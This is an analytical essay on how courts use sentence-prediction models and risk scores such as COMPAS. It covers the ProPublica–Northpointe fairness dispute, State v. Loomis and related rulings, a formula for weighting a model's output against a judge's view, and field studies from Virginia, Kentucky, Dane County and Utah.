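A model that predicts prison terms describes what judges have usually done in similar cases, and a risk score describes how likely people like the defendant are to reoffend. Even if both were accurate, neither would show what sentence the defendant deserves, though it is easy to treat them as if they did.

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Assault Sentence Prediction in New Zealand*, Rodger, Lensen and Betkier (2022) used 302 assault decisions from New Zealand courts to train a simple model. Its predictions differed from the sentences judges imposed by 11.76 months on average. They explain that this measures only disagreement with the judge, because nobody knows what the correct sentence would have been. They also doubt that the difference could ever come close to zero, since judges are not consistent with each other. When the model and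 a judge disagree, the judge may be the one departing from how other judges sentence.

When hundreds of judges have thought about similar cases, their individual quirks should cancel out, so the usual sentence may be closer to the deserved one than any single judge's view. But averaging doesn't remove mistakes that judges share. If a country's courts have punished drug possession too harshly for twenty years, the average of their sentences will be too harsh as well.

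Judges do not reach their sentences independently of one another. In New Zealand, appeal courts issue guideline judgments, which set bands for a judge's starting point. For wounding with intent to cause grievous bodily harm, the lowest band is three to six years. If the appeal court set that band too high, a thousand later sentences would all repeat the mistake, and the output of a model trained on them would make it look like a consensus.

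Another reason for judges to care about the usual sentence is that similar offenders should receive similar treatment. New Zealand's sentencing law treats this consistency as a principle in its own right. The principle can justify looking at a predicted sentence even if nobody believes past sentences were ideal. But it applies only if the cases are similar in the ways that matter, and the judge has to establish that from the facts.

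The step from risk to desert is worse, because the same fact can raise one and lower the other. If a 19-year-old and a 45-year-old commit the same assault and neither has a criminal record, a risk score that accounts for age will be higher for the 19-year-old, because young adults reoffend more often. Yet courts often punish young people less, on the grounds that they have less self-control and more capacity to change. In New Zealand, age is one of the personal circumstances that can move a sentence away from its starting point. Better prediction would not settle this conflict, because the 19-year-old may really be more likely to reoffend and also deserve less punishment.

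A judge can still consider risk, since protecting the public is a lawful purpose of sentencing, but the judge needs to know what went into the score. Suppose the judge starts at 48 months for the 19-year-old and takes off 20% for youth, which leaves about 38. The judge then sees the label "high risk" and adds 20%, which brings the sentence back to about 46. If the score was high mainly because of the defendant's age, the judge has cancelled most of the discount without deciding that youth should count for so little.

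### Groups and individuals

A risk score of 60% means that about 60 out of every 100 people with similar characteristics reoffended. It doesn't measure anything inside the defendant. Group data can still help a court assess an individual, though some critics conclude that it can't. A judge's own impression that a defendant will return to court within a year also relies on experience with other defendants, usually fewer than the score is based on.

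A risk score is hard to apply to an individual because everyone belongs to many groups with different reoffending rates. Perhaps 60% of 19-year-old men with a previous conviction for theft reoffend, but only 35% of those who have since found steady work. Both figures can be correct, and a man in the second group is also in the first. If the score doesn't include employment, a judge who knows the man has steady work has good reason to think his risk is lower than 60%. If the score already includes it, lowering the estimate again would count his job twice. The judge can't tell from the score alone whether it includes employment.

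Predicted sentences have the same problem. An average error of 20% describes a whole test set, and the error in a particular case may be far larger or smaller. Chen and colleagues found that long accusations involving gangs were among those their model predicted poorly. Yet the model gives only a number of months for each charge, with no range. Similar past cases might nearly all have ended in sentences of 16 to 20 months, or the sentences might have ranged from 6 to 40. The judge would see "18" either way, although the prediction deserves much more attention in the first case.

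### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about bias in such tools concerns COMPAS, an American risk score that the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider, with warnings, in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The same year, ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of the black defendants as medium or high risk, but only 23% of the white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against black people.

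Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a score is fair if it means the same thing for everyone, and that COMPAS passed this test. ProPublica's own figures gave this claim some support. Of the defendants rated medium or high risk, 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants reoffended. Rodger and colleagues mention that other researchers also called ProPublica's analysis mistaken.

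The two sides' figures can both be right. Suppose a score labels people "high risk" or "low risk", and in each of two groups, 60% of those labelled "high risk" reoffend and 20% of those labelled "low risk" do. Each label then means the same thing in both groups. But 50% of group A reoffends overall, compared with 30% of group B. In group A, 75 out of 100 people must therefore be labelled "high risk", because 60% of 75 plus 20% of 25 is 50. In group B, the same calculation gives 25 out of 100.

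| Out of 100 people in each group | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 75 | 25 |
| High risk and reoffend | 45 (60% of 75) | 15 (60% of 25) |
| Labelled low risk | 25 | 75 |
| Low risk and reoffend | 5 (20% of 25) | 15 (20% of 75) |
| Do not reoffend | 50 | 70 |
| Do not reoffend but labelled high risk | 30 (60% of 50) | 10 (about 14% of 70) |

A person in group A who will never commit another crime therefore has a 60% chance of being labelled "high risk". A similar person in group B has about a 14% chance. This gap exists even though nobody has treated the groups differently on purpose and the labels are equally reliable in both. As long as the labels stay equally reliable, the gap closes only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or if everyone labelled high risk reoffends.

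Officials could close the gap by randomly changing labels in group A from high risk to low risk until only 14% of the people there who would not reoffend were labelled high risk. But then about 48% of the people labelled low risk in group A would reoffend, compared with 20% in group B. A judge who knew this would have to interpret the label differently depending on the defendant's group, which Northpointe thought a fair score should avoid.

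Which measure matters more depends on what happens to people with the label. A judge who wants to know how likely a defendant is to reoffend needs the label to mean the same for everyone, which favours Northpointe's measure. ProPublica's measure shows who is harmed by the mistakes. As with Louisiana's TIGER score, that harm is small if the label leads to counselling and serious if it leads to a longer time in prison. So the argument about bias in COMPAS was partly about what courts should use it for.

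Neither measure shows whether the records of reoffending are fair. Researchers can't observe crimes directly, so they rely on arrests and charges. Suppose 60% of the people in each group commit another offence, but the police catch five in six of the offenders in group A and only half of those in group B. The records will then show reoffending rates of 50% and 30%, as in the example, although the two groups reoffended at the same rate. A score trained on those records would predict arrests accurately but wrongly rate people in group A as more likely to reoffend. Leaving race out of the inputs, as COMPAS does, would not fix this, because a person's earlier arrests reflect the same policing.

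Accuracy tests have the same flaw when used on models that predict prison terms, because a model that reproduces the courts' harshness towards one group will score better than one that corrects it.

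## How much weight a judge should give the output

A judge who understands what an output means must still decide how much it should change the sentence. Suppose a judge has heard a burglary case and has 24 months in mind when a model predicts 36. A court system could adopt any of five rules about that prediction, ranging from giving it no weight to letting it determine the sentence.

| Rule | What the judge does with the prediction of 36 months |
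|---|---|
| Exclusion | Never sees it, or must disregard it |
| Corroboration only | Imposes 24 months, and could have cited the prediction only if it had agreed |
| One factor | Moves towards 36 as far as seems right |
| Presumption | Imposes 36 unless the judge gives reasons for another sentence |
| Binding | Imposes 36 |

If a judge may use an output only as corroboration, the prediction counts only when it agrees with the judge, so it can never correct the judge's mistakes and can only make a sentence look better supported. If the output is treated as a presumption, the judge can follow it with no work but must write an explanation to depart from it, so a tired judge will probably follow it more often than the facts justify.

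A risk score isn't binding until someone attaches a consequence to each level of risk, as Louisiana did when it barred prisoners with moderate or high TIGER ratings from parole. Most court rulings on how much weight to give an output concern risk scores, and the two American state supreme courts discussed below chose a middle level of weight.

### State v. Loomis

The best-known attempt to limit a score's weight is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and charged him with five offences. Loomis said he had driven it only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three on the understanding that the judge could still consider them. The maximum sentence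 for the two remaining offences was seventeen and a half years.

A corrections officer prepared a background report for the sentencing hearing and attached Loomis's COMPAS results. The results were three bars, each on a scale of one to ten, showing his risk of offending before trial, of reoffending in general and of violent reoffending. He scored high on all three. The report included a caution that the scores were "not intended to determine the severity of the sentence" or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless told the judge that the scores were factors in choosing the right sentence.

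The judge, Scott Horne, told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. Horne then ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the score had denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures. He objected in part to the secrecy of COMPAS. Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could find out how COMPAS weighed his answers. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that he could check the answers. The report listed 21 of them, including twelve arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole, and he was free to argue that the resulting scores were wrong. This reply is incomplete, because a defendant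 who can see only the inputs can catch a miscounted arrest but can't show that the formula gives arrests too much weight.

Loomis also argued that a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence. The court agreed that this would be a problem if the score alone determined the sentence, but thought a judge who also considered everything else would have more information about the individual. The state's corrections department expected its own staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases, and the court expected judges to exercise the same discretion.

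His last objection to the score was that it took gender into account. The two sides could not agree on how it did so, because the calculation was secret. The court accepted that men reoffend more often than women and that a tool ignoring this would misjudge both sexes. It also found no proof that Horne had relied on gender.

Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders, so using it at sentencing meant repurposing it. David Thompson, an expert witness for Loomis, testified that this made it unsuitable for decisions about imprisonment. The court partly agreed, calling the tool "a poor fit" for deciding how long or severe a sentence should be, because a sentence also has purposes such as retribution.

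The court allowed judges to use the score to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, to assess whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and to set the conditions of that supervision. Judges may not use it to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The score also may not be the "determinative factor" in the decision about community supervision, and judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

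The lists of permitted and forbidden uses overlap. Imagine two burglars on the border between prison and probation, whose cases differ only in their risk scores. The judge may divert the one with the low score. The other then goes to prison because of a high score, which is a forbidden use. Horne's reasoning has the same ambiguity, since he ruled out probation because he judged Loomis too risky to supervise, and that meant sending him to prison.

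The court also required a written warning in any background report that includes a COMPAS score. The warning must tell judges that:

- Northpointe keeps the method secret
- the scores identify high-risk groups and cannot pick out a high-risk individual
- some studies have raised the question of whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet tested it on Wisconsin's population
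- its makers developed it for the corrections department, not for sentencing.

An unsigned comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, also called *State v. Loomis* (2017), criticised the warning for not telling judges how much to discount the score. A judge who reads that studies "have raised questions" about bias does not learn how large the bias might be, and can't work it out because the method is secret. The comment suggested stricter measures, such as excluding tools with secret methods. It is right that the warning lacks these numbers, but a better warning could supply some of them by giving the tool's error rates for different groups. Judges might still not discount the score by the right amount, and researchers have since run experiments on the warning.

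After sentencing Loomis, Horne told a hearing that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis, concluding that the score had received "little or no weight". That may be true, since Loomis's record was bad enough to explain the sentence. But Horne had cited the score as a reason when passing sentence, and a different answer at the later hearing might have meant resentencing Loomis, so his later statement is weak evidence of what influenced him.

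Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack clarified that judges may "consider" the score but not "rely" on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record whenever they used it. She added that the court itself had not understood COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers at oral argument how it worked and got few answers, yet the court had refused Northpointe's offer to submit a brief.

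### Limits that other courts have set

Six years earlier, in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court had been more enthusiastic about such tools. Malenchik pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted being a habitual offender. He received six years, two of them suspended, and argued on appeal that the trial judge had wrongly counted his risk scores as an aggravating factor. The court held that scores "do not replace but may inform" the judge's decision, and upheld the sentence because the judge had used them only to supplement other evidence. Judges could use the scores to help decide how an offender should serve a sentence, but not to set its total length. The justices left trial judges to give the scores "appropriate weight", according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Justices say sentencing scores can be used*.

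The same limit worked against another defendant on the same day. A man convicted of child molesting argued that the trial judge should have counted his relatively low score in his favour, according to Case Clips' *J.S. v. State* (2010), from the Indiana courts' digest of decisions. The justices applied the reasoning from Malenchik's case and left his eight-year sentence in place. It is consistent to stop a low score from shortening a sentence if a high one can't lengthen it. Wisconsin's rule is less even-handed, because it expressly lets a low score keep someone out of prison.

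The Supreme Court of Canada took a different approach to untested tools in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. The service had known for years that the tools might be less accurate for Indigenous prisoners, but had not done the research to find out. The court held that the service had broken a statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners accurate. The court did not find that the tools were biased, and it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims.

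The approach in Ewert's case would suit courts too, although the case concerned prison administration and the duty came from a statute that does not govern sentencing judges. Wisconsin's justices also had a tool that nobody had tested on the local population, and they responded by warning judges about it. A trial judge can do very little with that warning, but a prison service or corrections department can commission a study.

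Federal judges in the United States have worked under something close to a binding output. From 1987, sentencing guidelines set a range for each combination of offence seriousness and criminal history, and with limited exceptions the judge had to choose a sentence within that range. *United States v. Booker* (2005) ended this system. A jury had found that Freddie Booker possessed at least 50 grams of crack cocaine that he meant to sell. With his record, the top of the range was 21 years and 10 months. At sentencing, the judge found that Booker had dealt in another 566 grams and had obstructed justice. These findings raised the minimum to 30 years, which was the sentence Booker received.

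The US Supreme Court held that mandatory sentencing guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because facts that no jury had found raised the maximum sentence. It therefore made the guidelines advisory. In *Gall v. United States* (2007), it told judges to start from the guideline range and to give stronger reasons for larger departures, but not to presume that the range is reasonable. The guidelines thus carry more weight than an ordinary factor but less than a presumption.

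*Booker* is a weaker precedent against binding software than it may seem. The court objected to who had found the facts and did not decide whether the grid produced good sentences. A binding model that used only facts the jury had found or the defendant had admitted might avoid this objection, which would not arise in countries where judges find all the facts. The grid also had the advantage over COMPAS that any defence lawyer could look up the rules and redo the calculation.

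### Can a factor count without being decisive?

The most important limit in *Loomis* is that the score must not be determinative, but it is hard to say what this means. If judges saw a score in every case for a year and would have reached the same results without it, the court could have switched the software off without changing any result. If forty results would have been different, the score was decisive in those forty cases. A ban on the score ever being decisive would therefore remove the only reason to show it to judges.

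Paul Zilly's case is useful because the judge said how much difference the score had made. Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and tools in Wisconsin. The prosecution and defence agreed on a year in county jail, with supervision afterwards. But COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violent crime, and Judge James Babler called the assessment "about as bad as it could be", according to Bruce Murphy of the news site Urban Milwaukee. Babler rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison.

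Zilly appealed, and Tim Brennan, who had helped create COMPAS, testified at a hearing in November 2013. Brennan had originally wanted to keep the tool out of the courts. He had softened on this but still disliked the idea of its being the "sole evidence" for a decision, according to a 2016 ProPublica article that Outlook India reprinted. Babler then cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have given the same sentence without COMPAS.

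The score therefore added about six months to Zilly's sentence, if Babler described his own thinking accurately. It was not the sole evidence, since Babler would have gone beyond the plea deal anyway, but it was decisive for those six months. Horne, by contrast, said that COMPAS had made no difference to Loomis's sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court treated this as a reason to uphold the sentence, so a score that had no effect could clearly pass the court's test.

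Roggensack's distinction between considering and relying has the same problem. She defined "consider" as including "weigh", and "rely" as "to be dependent". But anything a judge weighs can decide a close case, and the result then depends on it.

The best defence of the rule is that "determinative" means "sufficient by itself". On a panel of five judges that splits three to two, each judge in the majority makes the difference, but none of them could have decided the case alone. Similarly, a score may make the difference when the offence and the offender's record would justify either prison or community supervision, but a judge may not use it to send someone to prison when every other factor favours supervision. On this reading, if a first offender has a steady job and his score is high mainly because he is 19, a judge could not deny him probation on the score alone.

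This reading also explains why a judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. A defendant can dispute those reasons and a higher court can review them, even when the score's method is secret. The rule then governs how a judge justifies a sentence, which a court can check, rather than what the judge privately thought.

It works less well for the length of a sentence. Loomis faced up to seventeen and a half years, and the facts of a case might reasonably support four, six or eight. A score could therefore add two or even four years without exceeding what the other facts would justify, so the Wisconsin court was right to separately ban using the score to set severity. Even in choosing between prison and supervision, a judge already persuaded by the score can usually find other reasons to write down.

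### The statistical answer

The courts' rules leave open how far a permitted factor should move a decision. Statistics gives an exact answer to a simpler version of the problem, in which the judge and the model estimate the same quantity. Suppose both are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero, and that the errors are independent, so that knowing one tells you nothing about the other. The most accurate weighted average then gives the model the weight

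w = σ_J² / (σ_J² + σ_M²)

Here σ_J and σ_M are the standard deviations of the judge's and the model's errors. The model's weight is the judge's error variance, σ_J², divided by the sum of both error variances, σ_J² + σ_M², so the model should count more when the judge is less reliable.

If the judge's errors have a spread of 12 months and the model's have a spread of 18, the model's weight is 144/(144 + 324), or 31%. When the judge thinks 60 months is right and the model's figure is 40, the best combined estimate is about 54. The model deserves some weight even though it is clearly less accurate than the judge, because its errors sometimes cancel the judge's. The combined estimate has an error spread of about 10 months, which is smaller than either spread alone.

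But a model trained on judges' sentences picks up the mistakes that judges share, so its errors are unlikely to be independent of theirs. Both may also be working from the same inaccurate account of the facts. When the errors have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

w = (σ_J² − ρσ_Jσ_M) / (σ_J² + σ_M² − 2ρσ_Jσ_M)

A correlation of 0.5 is plausible for this kind of model. The model's weight is then (144 − 108)/(468 − 216), or 14%, and the combined estimate in the example rises to about 57 months.

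The model also becomes much less useful. With the best possible weight, it reduces the judge's error spread only from 12 months to 11.8. A judge who wrongly assumed independence and gave the model a 31% weight would have a spread of about 12.1 months, slightly more than if they had ignored it. If the correlation reached two-thirds, the right weight would be zero.

This casts doubt on how Horne said he used COMPAS, which was to corroborate what he already thought about Loomis's chances under supervision. According to Northpointe's own guide, the scores came largely from criminal history, which Horne had already considered. Abrahamson cited a study in which four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted as well as COMPAS did. If so, the scores mostly reflected information already in the file, and their agreement with a judge's view should not make the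 judge much more confident.

The formula fails when the judge and the model estimate different things. A prison-term model estimates the usual sentence, while the judge is trying to find the right sentence for this defendant. Suppose a woman carried drugs because her partner had beaten her and threatened to do it again, but the accusation does not mention this. The judge thinks 24 months is right and the model predicts 60. Giving the model's figure a weight of 31% would raise the sentence to about 35 months. She would be punished with an extra 11 months because the model had no information about the threats. Averaging does not correct this gap because it is not random error.

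Nobody can measure the judge's error either, because nobody knows the deserved sentence. Researchers could give the same case to many judges and measure how far each judge's sentence is from the average, but the resulting weight would be sensible only for the narrower question of what sentence is usual.

The formula suits risk scores much better when the judge is also making a forecast. Before trial, a judge and a tool may both estimate the chance that an accused person will miss court, and court records later show who turned up. If the judge's forecasts had an error spread of 18 percentage points and the tool's had 12, and the errors were independent, the tool should get 69% of the weight. The judge would still have to decide, without help from the tool, how high a risk justifies jailing someone who has not been convicted.

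A judge can't average a risk score with a sentence, because the score is a probability and the sentence is a number of months. When Babler added six months for Zilly's score, no formula connected the score to the added time.

The weight a judge gives a predicted sentence should depend on why it differs from the judge's own, not on a fixed percentage. A judge who sees a large gap between the two should look for the reason. If the model lacked an important fact, as in the drug courier's case, the judge should give the prediction no weight. If the judge finds nothing unusual about the case, the gap is some evidence that the judge's sentence is out of line with others, and a modest adjustment makes sense. This works only if the judge chooses a sentence before seeing the model's prediction.

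### A higher court polices influence

Appeal courts rarely get clear evidence of what swayed a judge, but the Arizona court that ruled on the AI video of a manslaughter victim had it, because the trial judge had spoken openly about the video. Gabriel Horcasitas had shot Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in 2021. After Pelkey's sister played the video at the sentencing hearing, Judge Todd Lang said "I loved that AI" and called the forgiveness in it genuine, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026). Lang imposed the maximum sentence of ten and a half years, though the prosecution had asked for nine and the defence for seven.

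Lang had also said that he didn't hear the victim asking for the maximum sentence. The sentence was the longest the law allowed, so the video can't have shortened it. If the video had any effect, it made the sentence longer, even though its words were about forgiveness. A judge asked to give such material "appropriate weight" might not know whether it was leading them to a longer or a shorter sentence.

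Horcasitas had not objected at the hearing, so on appeal he had to show a fundamental error, and he did. The appeal judges could not measure the video's effect, but they found "no question it played a role". They compared the video, which did not record a real event, with photographs from an earlier murder case that showed a police officer's children at his grave. Those photographs had come close to the limit of what a sentencing judge may see, and the video "crossed that line" (Gault, 2026, *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*).

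Wisconsin had relied on a written warning to limit the influence of COMPAS. The Arizona video also began with a warning, in which the figure explained that AI had recreated him. Brown explains that the appeal judges held that this could not fix the problem, because the video still presented the sister's beliefs as the victim's own. They ruled the video out and ordered a new sentence, without trying to work out how much weight an unreliable item should have had.

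A COMPAS score differs because it involves no false claim about who is speaking, and some evidence supports its accuracy. But the Arizona approach would be reasonable for a score that a prosecutor presented as a fact about the defendant, or for a tool that nobody had tested. The court would decide whether the output was reliable enough to use before deciding how much weight to give it.

The appeal court can keep the video out of the second hearing, but this remedy has limits. According to Gault, the new sentencing will be before the same judge, Lang, who has already seen the video, and Pelkey's sister is prepared to read the script aloud herself.

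## How much weight judges give it in practice

Judges Horne and Babler, who sentenced Loomis and Zilly, could only say what they thought they would have done without COMPAS. Researchers can better estimate the influence of such tools by comparing many similar cases in which judges did and did not see a score, or saw different recommendations. Most of this field evidence comes from the United States and concerns risk scores rather than predicted sentences.

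### Virginia's felony courts

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. To free up prison beds, the state also set out to keep 25% of nonviolent offenders out of prison and jail, using a risk score to choose them. In July 2002 it began using the score statewide for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences for whom the state's guidelines recommended prison or jail. A probation officer or prosecutor added up points for facts such as age, gender, employment and criminal record. If the total fell below a cutoff, a ticked box on the judge's cover sheet recommended "Alternative Punishment", such as probation instead of jail, but the judge was free to ignore the recommendation.

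In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the score, but with no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. In a longer draft, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) measured the response by comparing offenders just below the cutoff with those just above it, who are nearly alike except that only the first group gets the ticked box. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet judges diverted fewer than half of all the people the tool recommended for diversion.

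This comparison is good evidence that the box mattered, but only for people near the cutoff. It also doesn't separate the judge's use of the score from the lawyers', because most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and the lawyers could see the score while they negotiated. Some of the 23% may therefore reflect the weight that prosecutors gave the score.

Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect by comparing offenders who were eligible for a score with offenders who were not, before and after the tool was introduced. The paper's online appendix, Stevenson and Doleac (2023), gives results for about 64,600 defendants. Incarceration rose by 1 percentage point, sentences lengthened by about 4%, and the share of offenders convicted of a new felony within three years rose by 0.8 points. None of these changes is statistically significant at the 5% level. Judges had shortened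 sentences for people with low scores and lengthened them for people with high scores, and these changes roughly cancelled out. If this had kept the more dangerous people locked up, reconvictions should have fallen, but the margin of error allows for only a very small fall.

The conflict over age described earlier partly explains this, because youth raises a risk score but is often a reason for leniency. Among defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence, before the same judge, young defendants got sentences about 23% shorter than older ones, so these judges mostly favoured leniency. That is a defensible use of discretion, since sentencing has purposes other than preventing crime. But in the same comparison, black defendants got sentences about 12% longer than other defendants, which no purpose of sentencing justifies.

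Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. Overall incarceration would have fallen, but young defendants would have received longer sentences. In the 2019 draft, judges' actual use of the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. Full compliance would have raised it by 15 points and raised their relative sentence length by 53%.

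The simulated fall in incarceration depends on how "following the tool" is defined, because the tool recommended diversion for low-risk people but did not specify an exact sentence for anyone. In the appendix's four alternative simulations, incarceration fell by 7 to 19 points in three and rose by about 5 points in the other. None of the four can show how lawyers would have bargained if the score had been binding.

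Judges may also have been right not to give this score much weight. In pairs of offenders where only one was later reconvicted, the score ranked that one as riskier about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Stevenson and Doleac built a more complex model with more data, and its rate was 59%. They point out that the task was hard because the offenders were so similar. Judges appeared to use the score less over time.

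Under Virginia's separate scoring system for sex offenders, a high score raised the top of the recommended range by 50%, 100% or 300%, and a low score changed nothing, so officially the tool could only make sentences longer. People just above a cutoff did get longer sentences, but sentences for rape fell on average after the tool was introduced, which its designers did not intend. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score made it politically safer for judges to be lenient, because they could point to it if voters or legislators blamed them for a later crime. The number of cases was small and the explanation is a guess, but there is better evidence for the same idea from Kentucky.

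### Kentucky and the effect of a recommendation

Judges usually get a prediction and a recommendation together, so it is hard to tell which one influences them. In Kentucky the prediction came first. The state has used pretrial risk assessments since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. In early 2011 a pretrial officer would telephone a judge, describe the case and perhaps mention whether the defendant's risk was low, moderate or high, and the judge would set bail within minutes. From June 8, 2011, a new law required judges to consider the risk level and recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

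Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. About 90% of the cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had waived money bail in only 32% of cases before a law introduced new recommendations. High-risk cases got no new recommendation, so they served as the comparison group. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the rate of release without money bail started at 31% and rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group.

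Some of that rise might have come from judges who had not previously asked about the risk level. Albright estimated that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases, and adjusted for the rest. After this adjustment, the recommendation alone made defendants near the line between moderate and high risk 30–40% more likely to be released without money bail, a rise of five or six percentage points from about 16%.

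Another test looked at people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. A judge can easily see without a tool that they are low risk, but their rate of release without money bail also rose by about 15 points. Albright argues that the recommendation changed who would take the blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can say it came from the legislature.

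The data fit this explanation but do not prove it. Some judges may have felt they ought to respect a new law, rather than feared blame or trusted the algorithm. The data also cover less than three months before the change. Evidence from elections gives the blame theory some support. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct before trial changed little. An approaching election gives a judge no new information about a defendant, so the extra weight must have had another cause.

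After Kentucky's reform, judges still set money bail for about half the people whom the law recommended releasing without it. The Intercept (2020) reports that release without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. But Megan Stevenson, who first evaluated the reform in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found only a small increase in the number of people who got out of jail before trial. Presumably some of the people released without bail would otherwise have paid it. Stevenson also found that the change in bail-setting wore off as judges returned to their old habits. A brief on Kentucky and Virginia from the American Constitution Society (2018) reports "little to no impact" on incarceration in both states and "tremendous variation" in how closely individual judges followed the tools. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute adds that Kentucky's tool increased racial disparities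 in pretrial release.

### The Dane County trial

Kentucky's law changed several things at once, a problem that a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe it as the first real-world trial of how a risk score affects judges' decisions. It ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and covered the first hearing after an arrest, where a judicial officer called a commissioner decides whether the accused must pay cash bail or can leave on a "signature bond", a signed promise to return to court.

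A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and staff gave the commissioner a printout of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) only when the number was even. The PSA uses age and criminal history to score the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags an elevated risk of violence. A local formula turned the scores into a recommendation for either a signature bond or cash bail. In every case, the commissioner had a police officer's account of the arrest and could hear from the lawyers.

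A score might matter in a close case, such as one heard by Commissioner Brian Asmus. The defendant had three pending misdemeanour cases, one over a fight with his fiancée, and had already missed a court date. The PSA recommended a signature bond. Asmus said, "Well, I think it's a close call," and followed the recommendation, according to the Associated Press (2019). The man came to court two months later with no new crimes on his record, but broke his promise two months after that, PBS Wisconsin reports. This one case can't show whether the recommendation was wrong, because nobody knows what he would have done if Asmus had set cash bail.

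*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared commissioners' decisions in the first 1,891 cases with what the PSA recommended. Decisions matched the recommendation about 70% of the time when commissioners did not see the PSA and about 76% of the time when they did. Seeing it made commissioners stricter with some people and more lenient with others, so the overall share of signature bonds stayed at about 75%.

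The same researchers' lab ran a similar trial in four Utah counties, where judges decided from paper files with no hearing. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 9,855 cases. The Utah judges were much harsher than the PSA, whereas the Dane County commissioners had been more lenient.

| How often the decision matched the recommendation | PSA not shown | PSA shown |
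|---|---|---|
| Dane County, all cases | 70% | 76% |
| Dane County, PSA recommended release without cash bail | 85% | 89% |
| Dane County, PSA recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Utah, all cases | 42% | 48% |
| Utah, PSA recommended release without cash bail | 20% | 28% |
| Utah, PSA did not recommend such release | 85% | 84% |

Showing judges the PSA raised their agreement with its recommendations by about six percentage points in both Dane County and Utah. Commissioners in Dane County would otherwise have disagreed with about 30% of the recommendations, so showing the PSA removed roughly one disagreement in five there. In Utah it removed about one in ten. Judges in both places evidently kept most of their own habits, which differed between the two places far more than the tool's effect did.

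Griffin, Danser and colleagues published the final results from Dane County in January 2024, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They found that the PSA had moved commissioners' decisions modestly towards its recommendations. For example, among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 58% got a signature bond when the commissioner did not see the PSA and 45% when the commissioner did. Most of the drop was offset by more bail of $500 or less. But 28% of people in the PSA group committed a new offence before their case ended, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

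Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. The PSA may have been poor at telling high-risk people from low-risk ones in Dane County. Bail may also have had little effect on behaviour, since they estimate that only about 5% of the people arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. In that case, even perfect predictions would have done little good, because no decision available to commissioners would have changed what most people did. In the Utah paper, Imai and colleagues make the related criticism that a risk score predicts what someone will do if released, but a judge also needs to know whether bail would make a difference.

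The trial measured the effect of adding a printout to the process, which is slightly different from its effect on the commissioner's thinking, because the lawyers also saw it and may have changed their arguments. Commissioners saw the PSA in half of their cases, so they may have learned its patterns and applied them in the other half, which would make its effect look smaller than it was. The estimate may also depend on which judges take part. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate judges with different biases and examine how those biases affect the result.

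### The judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score alone

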